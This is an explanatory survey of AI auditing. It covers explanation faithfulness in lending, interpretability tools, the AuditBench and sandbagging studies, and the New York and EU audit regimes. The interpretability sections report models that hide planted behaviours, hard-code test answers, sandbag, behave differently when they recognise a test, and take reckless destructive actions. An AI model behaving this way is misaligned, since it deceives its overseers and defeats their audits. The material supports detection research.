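American lenders that refuse an application must send an adverse action notice stating the "principal reasons" for the refusal. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the rules and their purposes require these reasons to reflect the actual basis of the model's decision. The European Union's AI Act has several duties to explain. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026) compares these duties with the available explanation methods.

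| Duty | What it requires | What explanation methods supply | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| US adverse action notice | The principal reasons for a refusal | The features that lowered the score most | Whether changing them would change the decision |
| AI Act, Article 86 | A clear and meaningful explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision | The features behind the model's output | How staff used that output |
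| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions on the system's limits, how to interpret its output and how to oversee it | Explanations of individual outputs | The system's overall limits, which testing has to establish |

Attribution comes closest to meeting the American duty. "Why did you refuse me?" can reasonably mean "What set me apart from the average applicant?", and SHAP is designed to answer that. It is a poor guide to what the applicant should change. A counterfactual explanation is better for that, but it may leave out a major reason for the refusal because it gives only the smallest change that would have led to approval. Article 86 is meant to help people contest decisions, so they may need both kinds of explanation, along with an account of what the staff did.

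Sovrano and colleagues gave SHAP full marks for identifying the features that influence a model's output and leaving out only irrelevant ones. They reached these marks by using expert judgement to revise initial estimates from ChatGPT. The example of h shows that the marks are too generous, because a feature that affects the output can have an exact SHAP score of zero.

It is also unclear how a regulator should measure faithfulness. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.9 that it should refuse an applicant, and one proposed notice cites debt as the reason while another cites income. The sufficiency test keeps only the stated reason and measures how much of the 0.9 remains. The comprehensiveness test removes the stated reason and measures how far the probability falls.

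| Stated reason | Probability with only that reason | Probability without it |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Income | 0.5 | 0.7 |

Debt is the better explanation by sufficiency, because debt alone preserves more of the probability. Income is better by comprehensiveness, because removing it changes the probability more. This can happen if low income matters mainly in combination with something else, such as missed payments. Shanklin and colleagues prove that these criteria, and a third designed for attribution scores, can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. They also examine an American bank's proposal to choose reasons by their average contribution under a version of SHAP, and conclude that the purpose of the notices justifies some of the proposal's choices but leaves others open. An auditor who reports that a lender's explanations are "faithful" should therefore say which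 test they used.

An auditor can check the notices against the model by taking a sample of refused applicants, changing each stated reason to a value typical of approved applicants, and counting how many refusals become approvals. The auditor can then do the same for factors that the notices never mention. If an unmentioned factor reverses more decisions than the stated ones, the lender has a problem, even if the notices sound plausible. For example, a lender that copied Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning into its notices might have cited applicants' debts when changing their religion would have reversed the refusal.

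## What does examining a model's internals add to an audit?

Feature scores and a model's written reasoning can both leave out what drove a decision. An auditor with white-box access can look for the missing factors in the model's activations. These are numbers, and it is hard to turn them into findings an auditor can use, such as whether the model recognised a test. Researchers have several tools for interpreting activations, and some developers now use them before releasing a model.

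### Tools that read activations

A probe tests for one property the auditor chose in advance. In its simplest form, it is a list of weights, one for each activation in a layer, which the auditor gets by comparing examples that have the property with examples that don't. Suppose a layer has two activations and the probe's weights are 2 and −1. A token with activations 0.6 and 0.2 scores 2 × 0.6 − 0.2 = 1.0, and a token with activations 0.1 and 0.4 scores −0.2. The score for the two-token text is the average, 0.4. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) uses this procedure at every layer to detect whether a model treats a prompt as a test, and checks the scores on a dataset unlike the one used to build the probe.

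With a sparse autoencoder, the auditor doesn't have to choose a property first. Single units in a network often respond to several unrelated things, so the autoencoder rewrites a layer's activations as a mixture of "features", each of which ideally corresponds to one idea. If a is the list of activations, it looks for

a ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …,

where each d is a fixed pattern of activations and each f is the strength of that pattern in the current input. In a common version, training minimises

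‖a − Σ fᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |fᵢ|.

The first term measures how badly the mixture reproduces the activations. The second penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. There may be many thousands of patterns, but only a few are active on any one token.

The features come without names, so another language model usually labels each one based on the passages in which it is strongest. The auditor then sees a list of labels beside each token. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's work on its April 2026 model Claude Mythos Preview, lists labels such as "security bypass", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing".

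Other tools produce words directly. The logit lens applies the model's final step to a middle layer and shows which words the model would predict if it stopped there. An activation oracle is a language model trained to take another model's activations as input and answer questions about them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a tool that uses two language models. One describes an activation in a few sentences, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information, but training does not explicitly reward true descriptions.

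All of these outputs contain noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved lens for middle layers that works mainly by discarding groups of activations that give poor readings, and then filters out spurious words. These steps make the output easier to read, but the auditor has to trust someone's judgement about what counted as noise.

### Tools that change activations or compare models

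To find out whether the model uses the information in a reading, the auditor has to change something and see what happens.

In steering, the auditor adds a pattern to the activations while the model is working:

new activations = a + c × v.

The pattern v is typically the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting sets of examples, such as honest and dishonest answers, and c sets the strength of the steering. The auditor then compares the steered answer with the ordinary one. If c is too small, the answer doesn't change, and if c is too large, the model's output stops making sense.

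Activation patching is more precise. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes how it measures the contribution of one component. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant aged 61 a 70% chance of approval, and an otherwise identical applicant aged 64 a 50% chance. The auditor reruns the model on the second application, replacing one component's activations with those from the first. If the chance rises to 62%, that component seems to account for 12 of the 20 percentage points between the two applicants.

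An auditor can also run the same texts through a model before and after a round of training and compare the activations. This suits routine updates because it focuses on what changed. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Minder and colleagues in which an AI agent used such comparisons to work out what the extra training had been about. It did so significantly more accurately than methods that only prompted the model. The auditor needs both versions of the model, though, and a fault already in the earlier one won't show up as a difference.

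### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, built AuditBench to measure how much such tools help an investigator. It consists of 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. One version invents citations when someone asks for sources on AI safety. Another subtly favours Russia's interests when discussing policy, and a third only praises Anthropic's researchers but treats everyone else normally. The team trained every version not to admit its behaviour when asked.

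Each behaviour appears in four models. Two learned it from documents describing it and two from sample conversations demonstrating it. Within each pair, one model was trained more strongly than the other not to confess.

The investigator was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the model under audit, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to submit ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if a separate model judged any of them correct. The researchers ran it 16 times with each combination of model and tool.

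| What the investigator had | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and bulk text completion | 58.0% |
| Chat and bulk sampling of user messages | 53.2% |
| Chat and bulk completion of half-started answers | 51.6% |
| Chat and reports from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Chat and honesty steering | 22.3% |

The three best tools are all black-box. In bulk text completion, a second AI model writes up to 100 openings, and the audited model continues each one as plain text rather than as a chat reply. An auditor doesn't need the model's activations for this, but does need an interface that accepts raw text, which many commercial chat services don't offer.

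How much the internal tools helped depended heavily on how the models had learned their behaviour. Among models that learned it from documents and had the weaker training against confessing, the investigator's success rate was 40.2% with chat alone and averaged 46.9% across the five internal tools. Among the corresponding models that learned it from conversations, the rate was about 34% both with chat alone and with the internal tools. Among models with the stronger training, the success rate was 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points lower with the internal tools than with chat alone. In the hardest group, no tool of any kind added more than 2.1 points.

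Among the internal tools, activation oracles and one type of steering each beat ordinary chat on eight of the 14 behaviours, while the logit lens and sparse autoencoders helped little overall. But even a weak tool could help with a particular model. One model was sceptical of AI regulation whenever specific legislation came up. The investigator identified this in one of 16 runs using chat alone, and in eight using a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and criticism of governments. It succeeded in 14 runs with an activation oracle and in 15 with each of two bulk black-box tools. None of the internal tools helped with the model that praised Anthropic's researchers, but bulk sampling of user messages raised the success rate from almost nothing to 15 of 16 in one version.

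These scores measure only how well an investigator finds problems that exist. AuditBench can't show how often a tool would lead someone to accuse a sound model, because every model in the benchmark had something to find and the investigator could make nine wrong guesses without penalty. Sheshadri and colleagues also warn that this sort of narrow training may leave unusually clear traces in the activations. A fault that arose gradually in ordinary training could be harder to see.

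### When good evidence doesn't help

Several of the tools produced relevant evidence, but the investigator failed to reach a correct answer from it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and looked for its causes in the records of the runs.

When the investigator had a plain version of text completion, which required it to write the openings itself, it never used the tool in two-thirds of runs. This probably explains much of the success of the bulk version, which generates many varied inputs from a single request.

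A tool can also distract the investigator. Models under honesty steering often produced false confessions, which the investigator then looked into. Petri's reports had a similar effect. One planted behaviour was withholding information from users who might harm animals, and the investigator found it in 60 of 64 runs with ordinary chat but in only 37 with the reports.

In other cases the investigator had the right evidence but drew the wrong conclusion, or none. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the answers that the tests expected. The autoencoder highlighted a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a fairly good clue, but the investigator responded with general questions about puzzles and code. Recognising that a clue fits a known fault is much easier than working out the fault from the clue, and published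 examples of successful interpretation usually show the easier task.

Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that the gap may narrow as investigators improve. Their investigator, Haiku 4.5, was a small model from 2025, so their results could well understate what a current model or an experienced person would do with the same tools. There is some evidence that better tools help. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI agents a natural language autoencoder to use in a full investigation of a deliberately misaligned model. The agents outperformed the baselines and could succeed even without the model's training data. That result comes from the tool's developers, and it doesn't isolate the effect of a stronger investigator.

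*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) gives a small example of how examining a model's internals can help an audit. An agent used interpretability to form the hypothesis that a model recommended bottled water too often, then checked that hypothesis, which an ordinary test could confirm.

### The sandbagging exercise

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise by the UK AI Security Institute that, unlike AuditBench, included control models and used human auditors instead of an AI investigator. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests despite being able to do better. The three controls performed to their full ability, but the team could give any of the five models odd habits, such as piling up double negatives, to confuse the auditors. A second team of three or four people had 160 person-hours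 to work out which models were sandbagging. They could read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception, but couldn't train the models.

The auditors classified one of the five models correctly. They identified one of the two sandbagging models, missed the other, and wrongly flagged all three honest models. Labelling all five honest without examining them would have been correct for three.

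The probes were more promising. Across many tests, they correctly pointed to deception in one of the sandbaggers that reading transcripts and changing prompts had not revealed. But they also raised false alarms on honest models with odd habits. The auditors had trouble establishing what a normal score looked like, so they couldn't decide when to believe a probe over other evidence. They relied too much on the transcripts, in which the odd habits also looked suspicious.

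In a second round, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. Training on a single correct answer to a test question restored the sandbaggers' full performance and exposed the one they had missed. They still got only two of the five right, because the same training sometimes improved an honest model too.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend this kind of training mainly to remove sandbagging rather than to detect it. That may be enough for an audit of dangerous capabilities, because an auditor who wants to know whether a model can help someone build a weapon needs its score after training and doesn't have to explain why the earlier score was lower.

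The exercise covered only ten models, including a practice round, and one team of auditors, so it can't give a detection rate for probes or any other method. The first team was also trying to beat the auditors, and it trained the underperformance in directly. Sandbagging that arose by accident might be easier to notice, for example because it showed up in the model's chain of thought. But a model that underperformed because of its own goals might be harder to restore to full performance with one example. After the game, with the answers known, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders and new probes and found them somewhat promising, but they don't treat this as strong evidence that the auditors could have won.

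### What developers measure before release

Internal tools are well suited to detecting evaluation awareness, because a model can recognise a test without saying so. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 lists evaluation awareness among the subjects of the model's alignment assessment. During the pre-release audit, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found cases where their autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model believed it was being tested but didn't mention it. They had to check such cases with other methods, including other interpretability tools, because a fluent description can be wrong.

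If a model detected that it was being tested, researchers can check whether this affected its behaviour. They use steering to weaken the activation pattern associated with being tested, then repeat the test. Suppose the model does something harmful in 10 of 1,000 ordinary tests and in 40 of 1,000 with the pattern suppressed. Its lower rate of harmful behaviour in the ordinary tests would then seem to depend partly on detecting them. The auditor should also try random activation changes of the same size, because almost any disturbance might make a model behave worse.

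Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic used this method on Mythos Preview in April 2026. When Anthropic suppressed the pattern in Claude Opus 4.7, released later that month, the model's deception increased more than that of any of its predecessors. By June, Anthropic had reported in its card for Claude Sonnet 5 that the model's internal representations apparently distinguished most tests from real use, but that this had so far affected its behaviour only modestly.

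*Section 4b*, a summary of part of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic also used software to sample the model's work regularly during training and check for features associated with deception, distress and cheating on tasks. In the card for Mythos 5, the model that later attacked a real software project in the UK institute's test, Anthropic concluded that when the model took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal, it was aware that they were transgressive. Behavioural tests can't easily establish such awareness. The conclusion is also a strong reading of the internal evidence, since a feature for wrongdoing could be active because the model associates an action with disapproval, whether or not that association affected its choice.

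*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the newest figures from the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, and a judge then scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the internal readings connected the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made.

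| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more |
|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

On a literal reading, being in a test influenced what Mythos 5.2 did in more than two-fifths of its audit. (A summary of the Mythos Preview card, *Section 4a*, gives about 29% for that model, but this counts transcripts in which the model privately considered that it might be in a test, so it doesn't belong in the table.)

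cheema's main complaint is that the card gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, in either direction or size. This matters a good deal for anyone relying on the audit. Suppose a model misbehaved in 10 of 1,000 transcripts, and awareness of the test had kept it well behaved in 430 of them. The relevant rate would be 10 out of the other 570, or 1.8%, instead of 1%. The error could also run the other way, since awareness can make a model more reckless.

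An outsider got a rough answer for one task without access to the model's internals. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), peralice gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task on which it could cheat. Fable 5.2 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Adding one line to the prompt, which said that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour, cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line cut Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and a model that has been told about a test may act differently from one that has worked out that it is being tested. But the result does show the direction and size of the effect, which the 43% figure does not.

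It also matters who interprets the internal readings. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique of the earlier card, points out that the evaluator models came mostly from the same family as the model being evaluated, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. An outside auditor could reduce this problem by having people, or another company's models, judge a sample of the same readings.

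### Incomplete readings

Tools for examining a model's internals describe only part of what it computes. A sparse autoencoder reproduces the model's activations approximately, and whatever it fails to reproduce is missing from the auditor's list of features. The list is also unreliable. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on models' internal mechanisms, reports that some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some change when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start.

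Another fault, called absorption, is a particular problem for auditors. A general feature can fail to activate on some cases because a narrower feature activates on them instead. For instance, a feature labelled "deception" might not activate when a model lies about money if the autoencoder has a separate feature for financial fraud. Lan and colleagues recommend checking how many known cases a feature detects before relying on it. Without this check, an inactive deception feature is very weak evidence that the model was honest.

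### Checking an interpretation

An auditor can compare a model's predictions on a test set of loans with what the borrowers did, but there is usually no equivalent record of what a pattern of activations means. Lan and colleagues describe two peer-reviewed studies, from 2023 and 2024, that gave seemingly credible but contradictory explanations of the same mechanism in a neural network. A third study later found that each was partly right, and that the two couldn't be compared because they used different experimental methods.

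Interventions help because they test whether changing the supposed cause changes the behaviour, but their results can depend on the auditor's choices. In activation patching, which copies activations from one run of the network into another, using a different pair of prompts or measuring the result on a different scale can change which components look important. The copied activations may also put the network into a state it would never reach by itself, which makes the effect weak evidence of how the network normally works.

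Some checks on an interpretability method take fairly little work. An auditor can run the method on a network with random weights, or train a probe on examples with shuffled labels. If the results look just as convincing, the method was probably finding patterns in noise. An auditor can also report results on randomly selected cases, including failures, instead of the clearest examples.

AuditBench and the sandbagging exercise are very useful because planting behaviours in a model is the closest auditors can come to knowing what a tool should find. These tests can show that a tool misses faults or raises false alarms, but they are weaker evidence that it would find faults that were not planted.

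### Moving to new cases

A tool that has passed such checks on one set of cases may fail on another. The lie-detection probes in Goyal and colleagues' experiments scored almost perfectly on the kind of lie they were trained on and much worse on others. In the sandbagging exercise, a habit as harmless as using double negatives disrupted a probe. On AuditBench, tools that helped with models that had learned behaviours from documents often had no effect or made things worse with models that had learned the same behaviours in another way. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models, so researchers should test auditing tools on models trained in many different ways.

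A probe that works on one model version may also fail on the next. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* suggests one way this could happen. If small models recognise a test mostly by its format, and larger ones by its context, a probe built around multiple-choice layouts might stop working on a larger model, even though that model is better at noticing tests. An auditor should at least repeat the validation on each new version, with examples that differ from those used to build the probe.

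### Is it worth the trouble?

Some doubts about interpretability come from people who work on it. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks to practical problems on which it could measure progress. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic on 3 December 2026. That team had long aimed to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts, and now concentrates on work likely to affect safety immediately or within about 18 months. Barez and colleagues also consider it unclear whether current methods are good enough for the serious failures that behavioural tests miss.

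Simpler methods can also work as well or better. On AuditBench, the best black-box tool beat every tool that examined the model's internals, and adding one sentence to a prompt revealed a large effect of evaluation awareness. An auditor with a week would usually do better to start with many varied prompts than with a sparse autoencoder.

Lindsey argues that work on internals should continue because the simpler methods may be getting weaker. Those methods depend on what a model writes, and Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Investigations of incidents also often depend on what a model had recognised when it acted, which its outputs may not reveal. These are good reasons to develop tools for examining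 internals, but they don't make the current tools more accurate.

For now, a sensible auditor would treat a finding from the model's internals as a lead to test by changing the input, much as they would treat an incriminating remark in a chain of thought. Where no behavioural test is available, as with a claim about what the model recognised, the auditor can check whether tools that work in different ways agree, such as a probe, a steering experiment and a natural language description. Agreement is weaker evidence if all three were developed on the same examples.

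Common standards would make evidence from a model's internals easier to judge. Barez and colleagues propose a framework that rates claims about a model's mechanisms on five dimensions. Lan and colleagues want a public platform where researchers post replications, failed experiments and criticisms of published work. Researchers would gradually derive guidelines for auditors from this material, and each claim would be traceable to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Lan and colleagues cite precedents such as the minimum reporting rules for gene-activity experiments, but caution that following such rules does not prove a study correct.

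Examining a model's internals could add the most to an audit when the model has a hidden objective that doesn't show in its recorded behaviour, since behavioural testing can't detect it. Two models with identical behaviour can still have different activations, so an internal tool could in principle tell them apart. Before relying on such a tool, an auditor would need to know how often it misses hidden objectives and how often it raises false alarms, measured on models much closer to real cases than those in AuditBench.

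## Have legally required audits of decision systems worked?

An outside auditor usually needs the company's cooperation, which the company can refuse unless a law requires an audit. In July 2023 New York City became the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software. The European Union requires yearly audits of the largest online platforms. It will also require a "conformity assessment", a check against the AI Act's rules, before a company can sell a high-risk AI system. Researchers have studied the New York law most closely, and most of their findings are discouraging.

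### What Local Law 144 requires

New York City's Local Law 144 applies to employers and employment agencies that use an "automated employment decision tool" for jobs in the city. This means software that uses statistics or machine learning to score, rank or classify candidates, and that "substantially assists or replaces" human discretion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law and explains the main duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An independent auditor must have examined the tool within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it.

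The audit is mostly arithmetic. To get adverse impact ratios, the auditor divides the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two by the rate for the most selected group. Some tools only produce scores and leave the selection to the employer. For these, *The Rules of the City of New York* require the auditor to use the "scoring rate" instead, which is the share of a group that scores above the median of the whole sample.

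The scoring rate can miss a large disparity. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, so the ratio of their scoring rates is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the top 20, and 16 of those are men, it selects 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25 that the published audit would not show.

Local Law 144 also sets no passing score, so it allows an employer to keep using a tool whose audit finds a ratio of 0.3, although other laws against discrimination still apply. Auditors don't have to cover age or disability, or check whether the tool picks people who turn out to be good at the job. Cen and Alur add that the law leaves auditors to decide how to access the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

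### Eighteen reports from 391 employers

The law relies on publicity: in theory, applicants read the audits and avoid employers that use biased tools, and those employers then demand fairer tools from their suppliers. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) tested whether applicants could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Most of the employers had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the sample leans towards professional jobs.

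The researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Only 11 employers had published both. The 267 employers that were advertising jobs in the city accounted for 14 of the reports and 12 of the notices. The students often found the search frustrating, and most of the documents they thought might be audit reports were something else, such as diversity statements.

The study can't establish that 95% of these employers broke the law, because employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them. One of the tests is whether the tool's output counts for more than any other criterion. Suppose two employers rent the same software. The law applies to the first, which gives the software's score a weight of 40% and interviews and references 30% each, but it may not apply to the second, which gives the score 35%, interviews 40% and references 25%. Applicants can't see these weights,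 and the law gives them no formal way to challenge the employer's decision.

Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for finding no audit documents from an employer. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may have notified candidates by email or post, or may have put the documents somewhere obscure. It may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or withholding an unfavourable audit. In the last three cases, an employer using a covered tool would be breaking the law, but an outsider cannot tell which of the seven reasons applies. The researchers call this "null compliance".

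Nobody can calculate a compliance rate without knowing how many employers the law covers. If 36 of the 391 employers used covered tools, 18 reports would mean that half complied, but if 300 did, the rate would be 6%. Consumer Reports emailed the employers for the researchers, and 26 replied. Of these, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, and another said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for New York jobs.

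Some employers seem to be withholding audits. Several auditors reported that clients had paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to publish it. One employer published a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups and later took it down, though it may have just stopped using the tool. Withholding a bad result can make financial sense. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, while a published ratio below 0.8 could help someone win a much larger discrimination case.

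The published audits probably show better results than the average audit. Wright and colleagues found 386 ratios in them, and only nine were below 0.8, the threshold set by the four-fifths rule. But auditors told interviewers that many, if not most, tools on the market violate that rule.

### What the published audits contain

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and one type of job. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, had published an audit.

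In this larger collection, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. This figure and the earlier one of nine in 386 can both be right, because the earlier study counted individual ratios rather than audits. Its reports averaged about 30 ratios each. If 2.3% of ratios are low and they are scattered at random, about half of all reports with 30 ratios will contain at least one. A low ratio for a single small group may also be due to chance.

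A bigger problem is that many applicants don't state their race or sex. In 83% of the audits, this information was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for most of them. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If n people in a group applied, s of them were selected, and x applicants didn't state their group, then the group's true selection rate lies between

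s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x),

on the extreme assumption that all the unknown applicants belong to that group. The lower figure also assumes that none of them were selected, and the higher one that all of them were.

For example, suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and another 50 applicants left the question blank. The audit reports a ratio of 0.8. But the women's selection rate could be from 27% to 60%, depending on how many of those 50 were women and how many of them were selected. With the men's rate held at 50%, the ratio could be from 0.53 to 1.2. Where the audits disclosed enough to do this calculation, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. Under a milder assumption, that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure was 28%. Both figures show that some of the audits can't rule out a ratio below 0.8, but neither estimates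 how many tools are biased.

In other cases the data had little to do with the employer. The rules let auditors use "test data" if there is too little real data, and DCWP set no requirements for the test data. About 16% of the reports used it. Some audits used scores from a random number generator, and another had data that gave every group exactly the same selection rate. Such audits can't show how the tool treats real applicants.

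Employers may also pool their data with other users of the same tool. Pooling gives larger samples, but readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit. Employers can set different cut-offs, so an employer's own ratio may be 0.6 even when the pooled ratio is 0.9.

The law also makes it hard to track a tool over time. Nobody keeps a central collection of the reports, and some employers replaced last year's report with the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found a 2024 follow-up for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Without version numbers, they often couldn't tell whether a changed ratio meant the tool had changed.

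### The auditors' side

Between July and December 2023, Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts who worked with the law (*Auditing Work*, 2024). Most of the auditors liked its aims but thought it ineffective. They complained particularly about the "substantially assists" test. Those who had followed the drafting said that software vendors and large employers had lobbied to narrow the law's scope.

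Getting data was one of the auditors' main problems. The law puts the duty on the employer, but the vendor usually has the records and has no obligation to share them with the auditor. One auditor called vendors' cooperation "one of the biggest obstacles", and others ran into non-disclosure agreements between vendor and employer. These audits need only outcomes by group, much less than white-box access, but auditors still had trouble getting them.

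Auditors also described practices that would make the results meaningless. Some guessed applicants' race or sex from their names, which the city forbids. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split because the national population has one. Assigning applicants a sex at random would make the two selection rates roughly equal, however biased the tool is. The guidance on selecting data is so limited that one auditor said "we could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results", but added that they would never do this.

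### Enforcement

DCWP has relied mainly on complaints, but applicants rarely know enough to make one. They would have to know that an employer used a tool, that it gave the tool's output enough weight for the law to apply, and that the tool had not been properly audited. In 2025, Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law.

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's work from July 2023 to June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the review called enforcement "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's complaints line, and 75% of those calls never reached the right department. DCWP had found one problem in 32 employers' published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems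 in the same audits. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

This comparison is better evidence about enforcement than the low number of reports is, because both sides looked at the same documents. It also suggests that anyone who reads an audit carefully can spot some violations, although this doesn't help with employers that publish nothing.

DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and, where appropriate, demonstrations of the tools. In 2026 it got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, and more money and staff. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that his strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws. In response, the law firm WilmerHale advised companies in November to list their automated hiring tools (*Don't Try This in New York City*,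 2026). If enforcement does become stricter, it will test the law better than the first two years did.

### Yearly audits of large platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) explains that the auditor must assess compliance with all of the Act's obligations to "a reasonable level of assurance", an accounting term for high but not absolute confidence.

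*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023) reproduces the requirements for the audit report. The auditor must describe the main findings and give one of three opinions: "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". Unless the opinion is "positive", the auditor must also recommend specific measures and a timetable. The platform then has a month to adopt them or explain why it won't. New York's audit law, by contrast, doesn't require an employer to act on a bad result.

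The first audits of the major social networks came out in late 2024. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examines the audits of Facebook and Instagram by the accounting firm EY and of TikTok by its competitor KPMG. It focuses on two duties that apply to recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see. Platforms must give users control over their recommendations and offer an option that doesn't use profiling.

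An auditor can test such duties fairly directly, for example by creating an account with a strong interest in football, turning off profiling, and checking whether the feed is still full of football. The Act's requirement that platforms assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as harm to minors, is much harder to audit. The auditor would need to know what large numbers of teenagers see, how it affects them, and what they would have seen under a different algorithm. An auditor can far more easily confirm that the platform wrote a risk assessment and held the right meetings, but this shows only that it followed a process.

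Accountants have a standard way of deciding how much checking is enough, and *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) notes that a draft of the detailed rules applied it to platforms. The auditor considers the inherent risk that a breach occurs, the control risk that the company's own checks miss it, and the detection risk that the auditor misses it too. If these are 40%, 25% and 20%, the chance of an undetected breach is 0.4 × 0.25 × 0.2 = 2%. Auditors can base such figures on long experience with invoices, but they have much less experience with recommender systems that companies change constantly, so "reasonable assurance" may mean less there than in a financial audit.

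Sampling also matters, and is the subject of *Doing Audits Right?* (2025). By the 3/n rule, if an auditor checks 60 decisions to remove posts and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be as high as 5%. The auditor would also learn nothing from this sample about posts that the platform should have removed but didn't.

An audit against the Act's obligations also uses the Act's definitions. An auditor could correctly report that TikTok complied with the ban on profiled advertising to minors without considering the influencer promotions that Solarova and colleagues found. Outside researchers are therefore still useful, and the Act gives some of them a separate right to request data from platforms.

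### Conformity assessment under the AI Act

The AI Act will require a conformity assessment for every high-risk system, but most providers will do their own. The provider of a hiring or credit tool will check its own quality management and technical file against the Act, sign a declaration and put the CE mark on the product. Outside bodies approved by national authorities will assess some biometric systems, as well as products such as many medical devices that already need outside approval. This year's postponement means these requirements won't apply before December 2027, so there are no results yet.

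This is a first-party audit backed by legal penalties. It covers much more than New York's law does, including training data, accuracy and human oversight. The duty also falls on the company that built the tool, which avoids the struggle to get data from vendors. But no independent party has to review the assessment of a hiring tool before the tool goes on sale, so a provider that chose a bad label for its training data will usually also decide whether that label was acceptable.

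The AI Act also lets providers decide that some systems on its list aren't high-risk, for example because they perform only a narrow procedural task. New York gives employers similar discretion, but under the AI Act a provider that claims the exemption must document its reasons and show them to the authorities on request, and a system that profiles people can't be exempt. Most tools that score job applicants presumably profile them.

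### What makes an auditor independent?

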